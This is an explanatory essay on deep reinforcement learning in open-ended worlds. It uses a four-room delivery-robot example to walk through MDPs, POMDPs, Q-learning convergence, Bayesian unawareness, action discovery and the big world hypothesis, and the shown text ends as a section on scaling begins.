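# Deep reinforcement learning from raw sensory data in an open-ended world

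## Agents, rewards and raw observations, and what an open-ended world adds

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts what it does next time, without being shown the right answers. Deep reinforcement learning adds a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. This lets the program work from raw sensory data, such as the pixels of a screen, whereas older methods needed an engineer to supply a simplified description. The approach drew wide attention in 2015, when the DQN agent learned to play 49 Atari video games from the screen and the score, and again in 2016, when AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol.

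Streets and kitchens change in ways that a video game does not, so a machine that works there will eventually meet something its designers did not anticipate. People disagree about how well deep reinforcement learning copes with this, partly because they use "state", "uncertainty" and "new" to mean several different things. A small example can distinguish these meanings.

### A robot in four rooms

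As an example, a robot carries parcels around a building with four rooms arranged in a square. The store is in the south-west corner, the kitchen in the north-west, the office in the south-east and the lab in the north-east. Doors join neighbouring rooms. The robot starts in the store with a parcel for the lab.

The program that chooses the robot's moves is the agent, and everything it acts on is the environment. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, counts the robot's own body and sensors as part of the environment, so the agent is only the decision-making. At each step the agent gets an observation from its sensors and picks an action, which here is to drive north, east, south or west. The environment then changes and returns the next observation and a reward. In this building the reward is 10 for reaching the lab, where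 the task ends, and 0 for any other move. Driving into a wall leaves the robot where it was. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and learning means improving the policy as rewards come in.

We assume for now that the robot always knows which room it is in. The room is then the state, a description of the present situation that is sufficient to predict what follows from each action. A Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of the field, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, and the rewards. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

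The agent tries to maximise its expected return. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, write the return as G = Σ γᵗ rₜ, the sum of the rewards rₜ at successive steps t, each shrunk by a discount factor γ. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 10 now, 9 one step later and 8.1 two steps later, so short routes beat long ones. The action value Q(s, a) is the return to expect after taking action a in state s and choosing well from then on:

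Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of landing in state s′, and V(s′) is the highest action value available there (zero in the lab, where the task is over). For the robot the values come out like this:

| Room | North | East | South | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store | 9 | 9 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Kitchen | 9 | 10 | 8.1 | 9 |
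| Office | 10 | 9 | 9 | 8.1 |

Twelve numbers are enough to solve the problem, because the agent can take the action with the highest entry in each room. It can learn these numbers without knowing the map, by starting with zeros everywhere and wandering. After each move, it shifts the entry it has just used towards the reward it received plus 0.9 times the best entry of the room it arrived in. The 10s appear first, beside the lab, and the values then spread back to the store. This procedure is Q-learning, and DQN is a version of it with a network in place of the table.

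A real robot gets a camera image rather than the name of the room. If the kitchen and the office have the same white walls, it can't tell from the image which of the two it is in, and so doesn't know which way to go to reach the lab, which is east of the kitchen but north of the office. A model in which the agent sees only observations and must infer the state behind them is called a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. The standard approach is for the agent to keep a belief, which assigns a probability to every state, and update it with each observation. Suppose the robot considers the kitchen and the office equally likely, and its microphone then picks up a hum. The probability of hearing that hum is 90% in the kitchen, because of the fridge, and 20% in the office. The weights become 0.45 for the kitchen and 0.10 for the office, so the probability that the robot is in the kitchen rises to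 82%.

Beliefs are exact but can take a lot of computation to use. Badings and colleagues note that computing the best policy takes polynomial time in an MDP but is undecidable in a POMDP, meaning no algorithm can do it in every case. Working systems usually keep a rougher summary of the past, called the agent state. The robot could remember which door it last came through, for example, and DQN kept the last four screens. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, define the agent state by sorting all possible histories into a finite number of classes, and they warn against confusing it with the state of an MDP. The agent state belongs to the agent and is not guaranteed to contain enough information to predict what comes next.

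### Why a table fails on pixels

The table works because the robot can visit every room often enough to fill every cell. Hugging Face's *Deep RL Course documentation* shows how this becomes impractical as the number of states grows. The practice tasks FrozenLake and Taxi have 16 and 500 states. A single raw Atari frame, 210 by 160 pixels in three colour channels with values from 0 to 255, allows 256^100,800 different images. DQN used a smaller input of four successive greyscale screens at 84 by 84 pixels. That is 28,224 numbers with 256 possible levels each, or about 10^67,970 possible inputs, compared with roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

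A bigger problem than storage is that a table learns each row separately, so what the robot learns about one image doesn't carry over to any other. If the robot stands a centimetre further to the left, the camera produces a different image, and the row for that image still holds zeros. The robot could work in the building for years and almost never see the same image twice.

A neural network calculates the action values instead of storing them in rows. It takes the 28,224 numbers as input and outputs one value for each action. Between input and output are layers of simple units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a fixed curve or threshold. When an estimate is too high or too low, the learning algorithm adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Every image runs through the same weights, so a correction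 made for one image also changes the values of others. Over many corrections, the units in the middle come to respond to features, such as an edge or a door frame, and images with the same features get similar values. When the robot is a centimetre further to the left, the network can therefore use what it has already learned from similar images.

This procedure does not check whether the network has learned the right features. If a red fire extinguisher hangs beside the lab door throughout training, a network that has learned to drive towards the red object earns as much reward as one that has learned to recognise the door, until somebody moves the extinguisher. A cue that predicts reward in training but is not what the task is about is called a shortcut. A network's advantage over a table is that it shares values between similar situations, but this sharing can also lead it to assign high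 values to the wrong actions.

### Three meanings of "fixed state space"

The term "fixed state space" has three senses, and deep reinforcement learning has clearly done away with a fixed state space in only one of them.

It can mean a list of states that somebody writes down before learning begins. Deep reinforcement learning does remove the need for this list, which is a real gain, because nobody has to enumerate 10^67,970 images or tell the agent which ones show a door. Neural networks were not strictly necessary for this. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010) point out in *MDPs with Unawareness* that RMAX, an older algorithm for ordinary MDPs, can discover new states as it goes and does not assume that the learner knows them all.

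The phrase can also mean that the agent works in the same world it trained in. Most deep reinforcement learning makes this assumption. Balloch writes that such methods presume the MDP in training and the MDP in use are as similar as possible, if not the same. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, trace the habit from a 1990s backgammon program through AlphaGo to systems that steered stratospheric balloons and controlled the plasma in fusion devices. In each case engineers trained a policy at length, froze it and then used it. The three argue that this worked because the environment did not change or was easy to simulate, or because the deployment was too brief or too local for much to change. Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests code to programmers, is an exception. It collects users' reactions and updates its policy every one and a half to two hours. Bowling and Elelimy question the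 mathematics behind the train-then-freeze approach. Researchers usually assume that the agent can start over or return to earlier states, which is true of an Atari game but not of anything that happens only once.

Finally, a fixed state space can mean fixed sensors and a fixed set of actions. Nearly all researchers keep both fixed, including those who study change. Balloch alters the rules of small worlds midway through training but holds the number of actions and the size and shape of the observations constant. Bowling and Elelimy drop most of the usual assumptions but still begin with finite sets of actions and observations. In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) mention one proposal that gives each task its own states and actions, and contrast it with all the multi-task frameworks they know.

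Fixed sensors and motors restrict an agent less than it seems. A camera can picture things that did not exist when it was built. Halpern and colleagues observe that if an action means a useful sequence of basic moves, then even a humanoid robot with a little over 20 joints to control has far more possible actions than its designers could program by hand. An agent can therefore gain new capabilities with the hardware it has, though it cannot gain a new arm or a sense of smell.

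### Open-ended worlds and novelty

An open-ended world keeps producing objects, rules or tasks that neither the designer nor the agent listed beforehand. Sigaud and colleagues give the simplest formal definition: a process is open-ended to an observer if, after any given time, it eventually produces something that observer considers new. Such a process must produce infinitely many different things, because the condition applies again after each new one. An open-ended reinforcement learning problem is a sequence of problems in which such a process generates the observations, the actions, the transition rules, the rewards or whole new problems.

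Whether a process meets the definition depends heavily on the observer. Sigaud and colleagues acknowledge that counting to ever higher numbers qualifies if the observer regards each number as new, and television static seems to qualify too. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) rules out static by requiring the system's output to be learnable as well as novel. *ROTATE* (2025) defines both terms. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting the item at time T after watching up to time t.

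- Novel: for every t and every T > t there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. If the observer stops watching, some later item will always be harder to predict.
- Learnable: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Watching for longer makes any given future item easier to predict.

Static fails the second test because the channels already seen don't help with the next one. This seems the better definition for judging a learner. It would be odd to fault the delivery robot for failing to anticipate noise, but fair to fault it if it copes no better after the building's tenth refurbishment than after the first.

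Nobody can observe whether the real world is open-ended in this strict sense, because no one can watch forever. The *big world hypothesis* gives a more practical reason to plan as if it were. It holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent in it that no agent can learn a final, best policy. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalize this idea in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. They model the environment as an unbounded computer that follows the same local rule everywhere, like the cellular automaton Game of Life, and the agent as a finite program running inside it. However large the agent grows, it always has less capacity than its world, and it faces a POMDP with infinitely many states. The result depends on the world being unbounded, and it doesn't measure how much a given robot in a given building would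 lose by ignoring everything outside.

Novelty is the smaller unit, a single change in objects, rules, other agents or goals that the agent did not meet in training. The literature defines it in two ways, one of which starts from the agent. According to *NovPhy* (2023), SAIL-ON, a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA, counts as novel whatever violates the explicit or implicit assumptions in an agent's model of the world. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2020) bases novelty on how much the world differs from the agent's experience. On this view the same object can be novel to one agent and familiar to another, as *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) stresses, and its degree of novelty is its distance from the nearest class the agent already has examples of.

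The other way to define novelty is by the environment. Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023), in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, treat novelty as the difference between two environments, regardless of the agent. They concede that defining novelty relative to an agent is more informative about how prepared that agent is. But under that definition, two agents with different pasts never face the "same" novelty, so a tester cannot compare them. In practice, experimenters combine the two approaches. They train an agent in one environment, switch to another, and rely on the training record to show that the change was new to the agent.

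Changes also differ in whether they alter the best route and how easily the robot discovers this. Repainting the corridor leaves the best route as it was. Locking the office's door to the lab blocks one route, which the robot will notice when it bumps into the door. The robot may miss a new direct door from the store to the lab, because the old route still earns its reward. Balloch gives the example of a door that once needed a key but is now unlocked. An agent that has stopped exploring may keep fetching the key forever.

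### Chance, ignorance and unawareness

The kitchen floor is now slippery, so when the robot heads east for the lab, its wheels spin one time in five and it stays put. The building also has an office that the robot has never entered, and a lift, of which it has no concept.

The slippery floor is a source of aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the environment and which more data does not remove. An MDP accounts for it through transition probabilities. The value of heading east from the kitchen is now V = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, which gives 9.76. From the store, the kitchen route now has a value of 0.9 × 9.76 = 8.78, compared with 9 for the route through the office.

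But the robot has never been in the office, so it does not yet have that 9. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which a visit can remove. Badings and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car whose controller knows only that the car's mass is between 950 and 1,050 kilograms. Weighing the car narrows that range, but the car will still not accelerate identically every time. The two kinds of uncertainty can also combine, as when the robot has crossed the kitchen three times and cannot tell whether its chance of slipping is one in five or one in three. An agent that can separate them knows where exploring is useful, so it might make a detour to see the office rather than measure the floor for the thousandth time.

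The lift poses a different problem. If a robot gave "there is a lift here" a probability of one in a thousand, evidence a hundred times likelier with a lift than without would raise that probability to about 9%. But a robot whose model has no place for a lift has no probability to raise. This is called unawareness. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) contrasts overcoming unawareness, which means enlarging the set of hypotheses, with standard learning, which refines probabilities over a fixed set. Its example is a doctor's assistant program that has no variable for a newly discovered gene. The program recommends a drug until a pharmacologist objects that the patient carries the gene, which makes the drug harmful.

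An agent can't easily tell that it is unaware of a relevant variable, because the variable's effects can look like chance. Suppose the lift's open door blocks the way from the office to the lab whenever the lift is at this floor. The robot records that driving north works seven times in ten and attributes the failures to another slippery floor. But the lift stays in place for a while, so the failures come in runs, and the result of one attempt helps predict the next. That should not happen in a model whose states are the four rooms. Innes and Lascarides note that, in general, when a relevant variable is missing, what remains may no longer have the Markov property.

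Innes and Lascarides consider covering every such gap in advance with an infinite supply of unnamed hidden states. They object that this doesn't help with newly discovered actions, and that an agent can hardly ask an expert about a hidden state that corresponds to nothing either of them can name. Halpern and colleagues also regard unknown actions as harder to deal with than unknown states. An agent that reaches an unknown state can apply the actions it has and see what happens, but it cannot try an action it has never thought of. Their agent knows that it may be missing something and has a special "explore" action that may turn up new possibilities. What it can achieve depends on how likely exploring is to succeed.

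A deep network doesn't fit this scheme well because it has no list of hypotheses from which the lift could be missing. When the lift first appears in the camera image, a network like DQN's returns four action values, as it does for every image, and these don't indicate that the image is unfamiliar. Each value is a single expected return, so it doesn't separate uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to ignorance. Whether the values are useful in front of a lift depends on which features the lift shares with things in the training images, and whether those features were the right ones to learn.

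### The claim and the ways to test it

The broad goal of the 2015 work on Atari was for an agent to derive efficient representations from high-dimensional sensory input and use them to generalise past experience to new situations. Even a screen that differs by a few pixels from all earlier ones, in a game the agent has practised for weeks, counts as new, because a table with one entry per screen seen has no entry for it. For an open-ended world, the claim that matters is the much stronger one that features learned from raw observations let an agent act sensibly on objects, rules and tasks that nobody listed and that training did not contain, or at least let it learn about them quickly.

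A proof relevant to this claim covers every environment that meets its assumptions, including ones nobody will ever build, which no experiment can do. But it does not apply if an assumption fails, and the assumptions usually involve tables and known sets of actions. The Atari and Go results show what learning can achieve at full scale, and Go has endless positions that no one has played before. But the agents were tested under the same rules they trained on, so even a perfect score could not show how an agent would handle a changed rule.

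Controlled experiments with a comparison group can trace an agent's failure to its cause. The experimenter changes one thing after training and measures how far the score falls before any further learning (a zero-shot test), how many steps the agent needs to recover, and what score it finally reaches. But someone has to think of the change and build it beforehand, usually in a small world where the available actions stay the same. No number of such tests can establish that an agent will keep coping, because, as Sigaud and colleagues point out, one would have to wait forever. A failure is more conclusive evidence that the agent can't cope, at least with the kind of change that caused it.

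Long runs in Minecraft, a game of mining and building in newly generated worlds, come closer to open-endedness in their variety and the length of their tasks. However, a single run has no comparison group, and if the agent began with knowledge from human players or text, its success may owe more to that knowledge than to reinforcement learning. Physical machines face the most demanding conditions, since friction, wear and bystanders affect them whether or not an experimenter planned for it. But trials are few and costly, and engineers choose the sites, so a robot may work well for a week in one building only because it has not encountered something that would make it fail, such as the lift.

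## Theory: what is guaranteed with a fixed set of states, and without one

The robot in the four rooms fills in its table of action values by Q-learning, and a 1992 proof shows that these values converge to the correct ones. But the proof assumes conditions that don't hold for camera images or a changing building. Later theorems drop some of those conditions but give weaker guarantees.

### The guarantee for a table

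Q-learning corrects one table entry after each move. If the agent took action a in state s, received reward r and arrived in state s′, the correction is

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The step size α, a number between 0 and 1, determines how far the entry moves towards the new evidence.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that if Q-learning stores its estimates in a table with a separate entry for each state and action, every entry converges to the true action value with probability 1. Their proof assumes an MDP with finitely many states and actions and bounded rewards. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often, and the step sizes for each entry must sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum.

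The entry for driving east from the kitchen, which starts at 0 and should reach 10, illustrates the condition on step sizes. If the k-th correction has step size 1/(k + 1), the initial zero has a weight of 1/(n + 1) after n corrections, which shrinks towards zero. If the step size is 1/(k + 1)², the steps add up to only about 0.64, so the initial zero always keeps more than half its weight and the entry never gets past 5. A constant step size of 0.1 doesn't shrink, so its squares add up to infinity, and on a slippery floor the entry would still jump about with every slip after years of practice.

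The proof treats the agent's experience as a deck of cards, one per move, each recording the state, the action, the reward and the next state. A random rule for drawing cards from the deck defines an artificial MDP, and the Q-table contains its exact action values. As the deck grows, each state-action pair appears on more cards, so the artificial MDP comes to match the real one.

With raw pixels, nearly every input would be unique. DQN's input has about 10^67,970 possible values, and a machine that had watched 60 screens a second since the Big Bang would have seen fewer than 10^20 screens. Watkins and Dayan concede that requiring infinitely many visits to every state-action pair is a strong condition, but they point out that no method could guarantee the best policy under a weaker one when rewards and transitions are random, as the theorem allows.

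In an open-ended world, the transitions and rewards that the table averages over also change, and shrinking step sizes make the table slow to adjust. Suppose the robot has corrected an entry 1,000 times with step sizes of 1/(k + 1), and somebody then locks the door. After another 1,000 attempts, the old evidence still has half the weight. A constant step size of 0.1 would halve the weight of the old evidence within seven attempts, but the proof would no longer apply. The proof also requires infinitely many repetitions, which are impossible for some events, such as the robot falling down a lift shaft.

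### What changes with a network

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, studied a simpler problem than Q-learning, in which the agent follows a fixed policy and only estimates how good each state is. They proved that the estimates converge if each one is a weighted sum of fixed features, such as "a red object is in view" or "distance to the nearest wall". This holds even with infinitely many states, which a table cannot cover. The proof requires the agent to learn from states in the proportions in which it meets them while following the policy.

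A corridor with two rooms shows how learning can fail otherwise. The estimated value of the first room is w and that of the second is 2w, where w is a single adjustable weight. The robot passes through the first room, then the second, then leaves, and earns nothing, so the correct value of w is 0. In this example w starts at 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and the step size is 0.1. On the move from the first room to the second, the first room's estimate is 1 and its target is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the correction raises w by 8%. This also raises the second room's estimate, by twice as much, so the target stays above the first room's estimate and the next correction from the same move raises w again. After 100 such corrections, w is above 2,000. If the robot also learns from the move out of the second room, each correction there cuts w by 40%, and w shrinks toward zero.

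DQN does not meet the sampling condition, since it learns from a store of past moves made under older policies. Its network is not a weighted sum of fixed features either, because the features change during training. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a nonlinear formula for which the estimates diverge even when the sampling condition is met. They called it "somewhat contrived" and left open whether neural networks can diverge in this way. Watkins had already shown that Q-learning may not converge correctly without a table. The lack of a guarantee does not mean that DQN will fail, and it learned to play dozens of games without one.

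Convergence alone would not guarantee accurate values. In the linear case, the estimates settle near the best weighted sum of the chosen features. If none of those features responds to a lift, the estimates cannot account for it, however much data the agent collects.

### Probabilities over a fixed list

Unlike these methods, a Bayesian agent keeps track of how sure it is. It starts with a list of hypotheses about its world, each an MDP with a prior probability. After every observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the likelihood of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. It chooses actions by their expected return across all the hypotheses, including the value of what it would learn. Such an agent makes a detour to an unknown office exactly when it expects the information to add more to its return than the detour takes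 away. Practical methods use exploration bonuses, extra reward for visiting unfamiliar states, to try to imitate this behavior with less computation.

Suppose the robot tries ten times to drive north from the office to the lab and fails every time because the lift is at this floor and its open door blocks the way. The robot has only two hypotheses, both about slippery floors. The table includes the lift as a third hypothesis, to which the robot assigns zero probability. The assumed probability of ten straight failures when the lift is parked there is one in ten.

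| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of ten failures in a row | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels slip one time in five | 60% | 0.0000001 | 0.9% |
| Wheels slip one time in three | 40% | 0.000017 | 99.1% |
| The lift blocks the way | 0% | 0.1 | 0% |

The robot ends up 99% sure of a hypothesis under which its experience had a probability of 1 in 59,000. If it had given the lift a prior probability of just 1%, the same ten failures would have raised that to 99.3%. But its prior for the lift was zero, and Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior, so no evidence could raise it. The robot's high confidence only means that its chosen hypothesis is much more probable than the others on the list. The robot could notice that every hypothesis on the list predicts its experience badly, which would be a good reason to look for a new one, but Bayes' rule doesn't generate new hypotheses.

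### Why seeing the whole screen may not be enough

An agent can also face hidden information in a game whose screen shows everything. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, consider an agent that trains on a limited number of levels and then plays new levels of the same kind. Each level is an ordinary MDP with a fully visible state. But many different MDPs fit everything the agent saw in training, and they differ in what happens in a new level. The agent can't tell from the screen which of them it is in. Ghosh and colleagues call this an epistemic POMDP, in which the identity of the MDP is hidden only because the agent's experience is limited.

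They illustrate this with a guessing game. The agent sees a picture and guesses what it shows until it is right, with a penalty for each wrong guess. On the training pictures, the best policy is to give the right answer. Suppose a new picture has, as far as the agent can tell from its training, a 60% chance of being a shirt and a 40% chance of being a coat, and the agent gets up to 20 guesses. A policy that always picks the most likely answer guesses "shirt" 20 times if the picture shows a coat, so it averages 8 wrong guesses. Tossing a coin between the two answers at every turn averages about 1. Guessing "shirt" first and then switching if that is wrong averages only 0.4, but the agent must remember what it has tried.

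So the best policy for new levels may have to hedge or use memory, even though neither would earn extra reward on the training levels. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy can be optimal in all but a tiny fraction of the possible levels and still do worse on average than choosing actions at random, if it gets stuck badly enough in the rest. Their method, LEEP, trains several policies on different subsets of the levels and combines them into one that spreads its choices across several actions where the policies disagree. LEEP did better than standard training on unseen levels of several video games.

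The robot would face the same problem in a new building with two unmarked doors. A policy that was always right in training might keep driving at the same locked door indefinitely. Hedging helps here because the robot knows about both doors. But the epistemic POMDP is a Bayesian model, so it hedges only among the MDPs that its prior allows. If none of those MDPs includes using the lift, hedging won't lead the robot to try it.

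### Searching for actions nobody listed

Halpern and colleagues allow the agent to start out knowing only some of the states and actions of its MDP. In every state it can choose an "explore" action, which leaves it in the same state but may reveal an action it didn't know about. Whether the agent can learn to act well depends on the discovery chance D(j, t), the probability that the t-th attempt to explore reveals a new action when j actions are still hidden and all earlier attempts in that state have failed.

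This chance can rise with time, as when someone feels for the power button on a new phone and rules out one spot after another. It can also fall, as in the search for a mathematical proof, where each failure makes it more likely that no proof exists. The chance stays constant if exploring means trying things at random from a finite collection.

Suppose there is one action left to find, such as nudging the lift's call button. The robot knows how much reward the missing action would bring, but not what the action is. The table gives the probability that the robot still hasn't found the action after t attempts, for two discovery chances that shrink towards zero.

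| Attempts so far | Not found, if D = 1/(t + 1)² | Not found, if D = 1/(t + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% |
| 9 | 55% | 10% |
| 99 | 50.5% | 1% |
| 999 | 50.05% | 0.1% |

In the middle column, the probability of failure after t attempts is (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16) and so on, which equals (t + 2) / (2(t + 1)). It never falls to one half, so the robot has less than an even chance of finding the action however long it searches. The same product left half the weight on the Q-table's initial zero when the step sizes shrank too fast. In the right-hand column, the probability of failure is 1/(t + 1), which goes to zero, so the robot eventually finds the action with certainty. However, a few searches last so long that the average number of attempts is infinite.

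Halpern and colleagues prove the general rule, assuming no single attempt is certain to succeed. An agent can learn to act near-optimally if the sum of the discovery chances, D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + …, is infinite, and no algorithm can guarantee this if the sum is finite. Learning takes polynomial time if the sum grows like the logarithm of the number of attempts, and exponential time if it grows like the logarithm of that logarithm. They conclude that robot designers should have engineers supply the actions when the discovery chance is too low.

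The URMAX algorithm extends RMAX with a rule for when to stop searching. With four rooms, a 10% tolerance for failure and a discovery chance of 1/(t + 1) on attempt t, the agent must make 243 attempts in each room. If it knows upper limits on the number of states and actions, it then stops exploring in that room for good. Otherwise, it repeatedly raises its guesses of these numbers and reruns the whole procedure.

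Two assumptions limit how far this applies to an open-ended world. First, the agent must know the discovery chances, which the algorithm takes as input, and it is hard to see where a robot would get them for things nobody has thought of. Second, the underlying MDP is finite and stays the same. Halpern and colleagues drop the assumption that the agent has the full list of states and actions, but they still assume that one exists. The proof does not cover a lift installed after the robot has finished its 243 attempts.

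One of their examples comes closer to a world without a full list. There can be any number of hidden actions, and the discovery chance is 1/(t + j), so more hidden actions make each discovery less likely. An agent that knows an upper limit on the number of actions can find them all in polynomial time, with any chosen probability below 1. If it doesn't know a limit, it can never be sure that it has searched for long enough, because however many attempts it has made, there is a world in the family where it had at least a 90% chance of finding nothing new and earns at most a tenth of what it could.

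An agent can also learn about something unforeseen from somebody who already knows about it. Innes and Lascarides extend the idea to unknown variables, such as the gene in their example of the doctor's assistant. Their agent learns partly by acting and partly from an expert, who can point out a better action when the agent performs badly. If the expert mentions an action or a variable that the agent's model doesn't contain, the agent adds it to the model. They prove that the agent converges to near-optimal behaviour even if it starts out unaware of factors critical to success. In their simulations, it converged faster when it kept what it had learned before the discovery than when it started afresh.

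This works for a robot whose operator can say "the lift is in the way". It shifts the difficulty to the expert, who must know about the missing variable and be available to describe it. The guarantee does not apply when a machine encounters something that neither it nor any person understands.

### Settling for a good summary

All these theories compare the agent with the best policy for the true MDP. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) uses a weaker standard of comparison and can therefore assume much less. The environment need not be an MDP with a manageable number of states. The probability of the next observation can depend on the entire history, and the agent gets one endless stream of experience without resets. Only the sets of possible actions and observations are fixed and finite.

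The agent sorts all possible histories into a limited number of agent states and keeps a Q-table for those states. (Dong and colleagues call them "aleatoric states" and use "agent state" for everything the agent stores.) The loss from this sorting depends on the distortion, which is the largest difference between the true values of the same action in any two histories that share an agent state. For example, the robot may be unable to tell the kitchen from the office, although driving east is worth 10 in the kitchen and 9 in the office, and driving north is worth 9 in the kitchen and 10 in the office. For a single delivery, the distortion is then 1, a tenth of the reward.

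Regret is the total reward the agent misses compared with a better policy. For rewards between 0 and 1, Dong and colleagues prove that the agent's long-run regret per step, measured against the best policy of any kind, is at most four times the distortion. There are environments in which even the best policy based on the same agent states loses at least one times the distortion, so the result is within a factor of four of the best one could hope for. With zero distortion, the regret over T steps is at most about

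(√(SA) + τ) T^(4/5) + SA T^(1/5) + τ⁵

where S is the number of agent states, A is the number of actions, and τ measures how long it takes to judge the average reward of the best policy based on agent states. The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The number of states in the world does not appear in it. An agent can therefore learn efficiently in a world so complicated that the value of the truly best policy would take forever to estimate.

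They demonstrate the idea on a simulated service station. Each customer pays $1 on arrival, and the agent can serve quickly, at a cost of $0.50 per step, or slowly for free. Slow service reduces the number of new customers, which depends on the station's reputation, measured by the longest service time among the last dozen customers. Two simpler agents stayed with slow service. One only estimated how often customers arrive and assumed that this rate would not change, while the other also tried a small change in service to measure its effect on the average reward. The Q-learning agent eventually discovered that fast service brings in more customers, although its table recorded only whether a customer was present, not the station's reputation.

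The guarantee can be weak in practice. At a distortion of 0.25 it is empty, because it allows a loss of four times 0.25, or 1, per step, and no agent can lose more than that. With 100 agent states and 4 actions, the first term alone allows about 3 × 10^11 steps before the regret per step falls to 0.1. This is an upper limit, and real learning could be much faster, but the limit is too loose to be useful for learning from pixels. DQN treats its last four screens as its agent state, so S, the number of agent states, would be about 10^67,970.

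In a sense, the theory covers new things such as the lift, because an environment that depends on its whole history can include a lift that starts running in the second year. But if the best action in the same agent state is to drive north in the first year and to wait in the second, the two values differ widely and the distortion is large, so the bound still holds but guarantees little. A better summary would separate the two situations, but Dong and colleagues assume that the designer chooses a fixed summary in advance. They mention MuZero, a successor of AlphaGo that learns its own summary with a neural network, as an example of what their theory doesn't yet include.

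### A world bigger than the agent

The big world hypothesis suggests that in many cases no summary will remain good enough. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022) already set out to build agents that live in a "vastly more complex world". According to Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), Khurram Javed, then a doctoral student at the University of Alberta, argued in a talk that for many problems an agent could not represent the best policy even with infinite data. Javed and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, developed the idea in *The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

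So an agent should keep learning even in a world that never changes. Suppose the delivery robot can store only 12 action values and works in a building with 4,000 rooms. Any fixed set of 12 values would be a poor compromise across all the rooms. If the robot spends weeks at a time in one wing, it does better to learn the values for that wing and overwrite them when it moves on. Here the robot needs to keep learning because it can store so few values, whereas in the locked-door example the world itself had changed. Kumar, Jeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, call this situation "small agent, big world" and argue that researchers need simulated worlds that reproduce it.

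Earlier formal versions imposed a limit on the agent, for instance on how much information it may store. In the version by Lewandowski and colleagues, the limit follows from the agent being a finite program in a world with infinitely many states. A program with 10 bits of memory, for example, has 1,024 internal configurations, so with unchanging input it must start to repeat itself within 1,024 steps.

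To measure how well an agent continues to adapt, they define its interactivity. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that produces the sequence x, and K(x | y) the length of the shortest program that produces x when given y. Then

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour)

Behaviour here includes the agent's observations and actions. A robot that stands still in an empty room has a simple future, so both terms are small. One that chooses its moves by coin toss has a complicated future, but its past doesn't help predict it, so the two terms cancel out. Interactivity is high only when the future is complicated and the past makes it much easier to describe. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's maximum interactivity grows with its capacity, and that an agent seeking high interactivity does worse if it stops learning.

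The second result concerns interactivity rather than reward, and an agent could have high interactivity without delivering a single parcel. In the version that Lewandowski and colleagues use for reinforcement learning, interactivity is the difference between the prediction errors of a frozen predictor and those of one that keeps learning. If learning stops, the two predictors are the same, so interactivity is zero by definition. Their proof for simple programs counts every change in the program's internal state as learning, so stopping learning there also means losing all working memory, which is more drastic than freezing a network's weights. The theorem therefore shows that there is a consistent goal for which learning must never end, but not that maximising reward in a particular building is such a goal.

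Lewandowski and colleagues tested whether networks can pursue this goal in an experiment with no outside world, where the agent observes only its own actions, each a list of 1,000 numbers. One part of the agent predicts the coming actions, while the policy is trained to produce actions that a predictor can predict only by continuing to learn. They compared two kinds of deep network for the policy, one purely linear and one with ReLU units, which output zero when their weighted sum is negative and are standard in deep learning. The linear network kept up its interactivity by producing a slowly changing wave, and deeper linear networks did considerably better. The ReLU network's interactivity collapsed, and its actions had no predictable pattern.

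Lewandowski and colleagues connect the collapse with loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn that other researchers have measured in more ordinary tasks. The comparison may favour linear networks, since the predictor was linear in both cases. Linear networks also cannot simply replace standard ones, because a stack of linear layers can compute only what a single linear layer can, which is far too little to recognise a door in a camera image. But the experiment is evidence against the idea that a standard deep network will keep adapting indefinitely as long as training continues.

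### Could a larger network outgrow the world?

Networks have become far larger and more capable. *Scaling Hypothesis* describes the view that intelligence is essentially simple units and learning algorithms applied to diverse experience at a large enough scale. If so, the world may look big only because today's agents are small.

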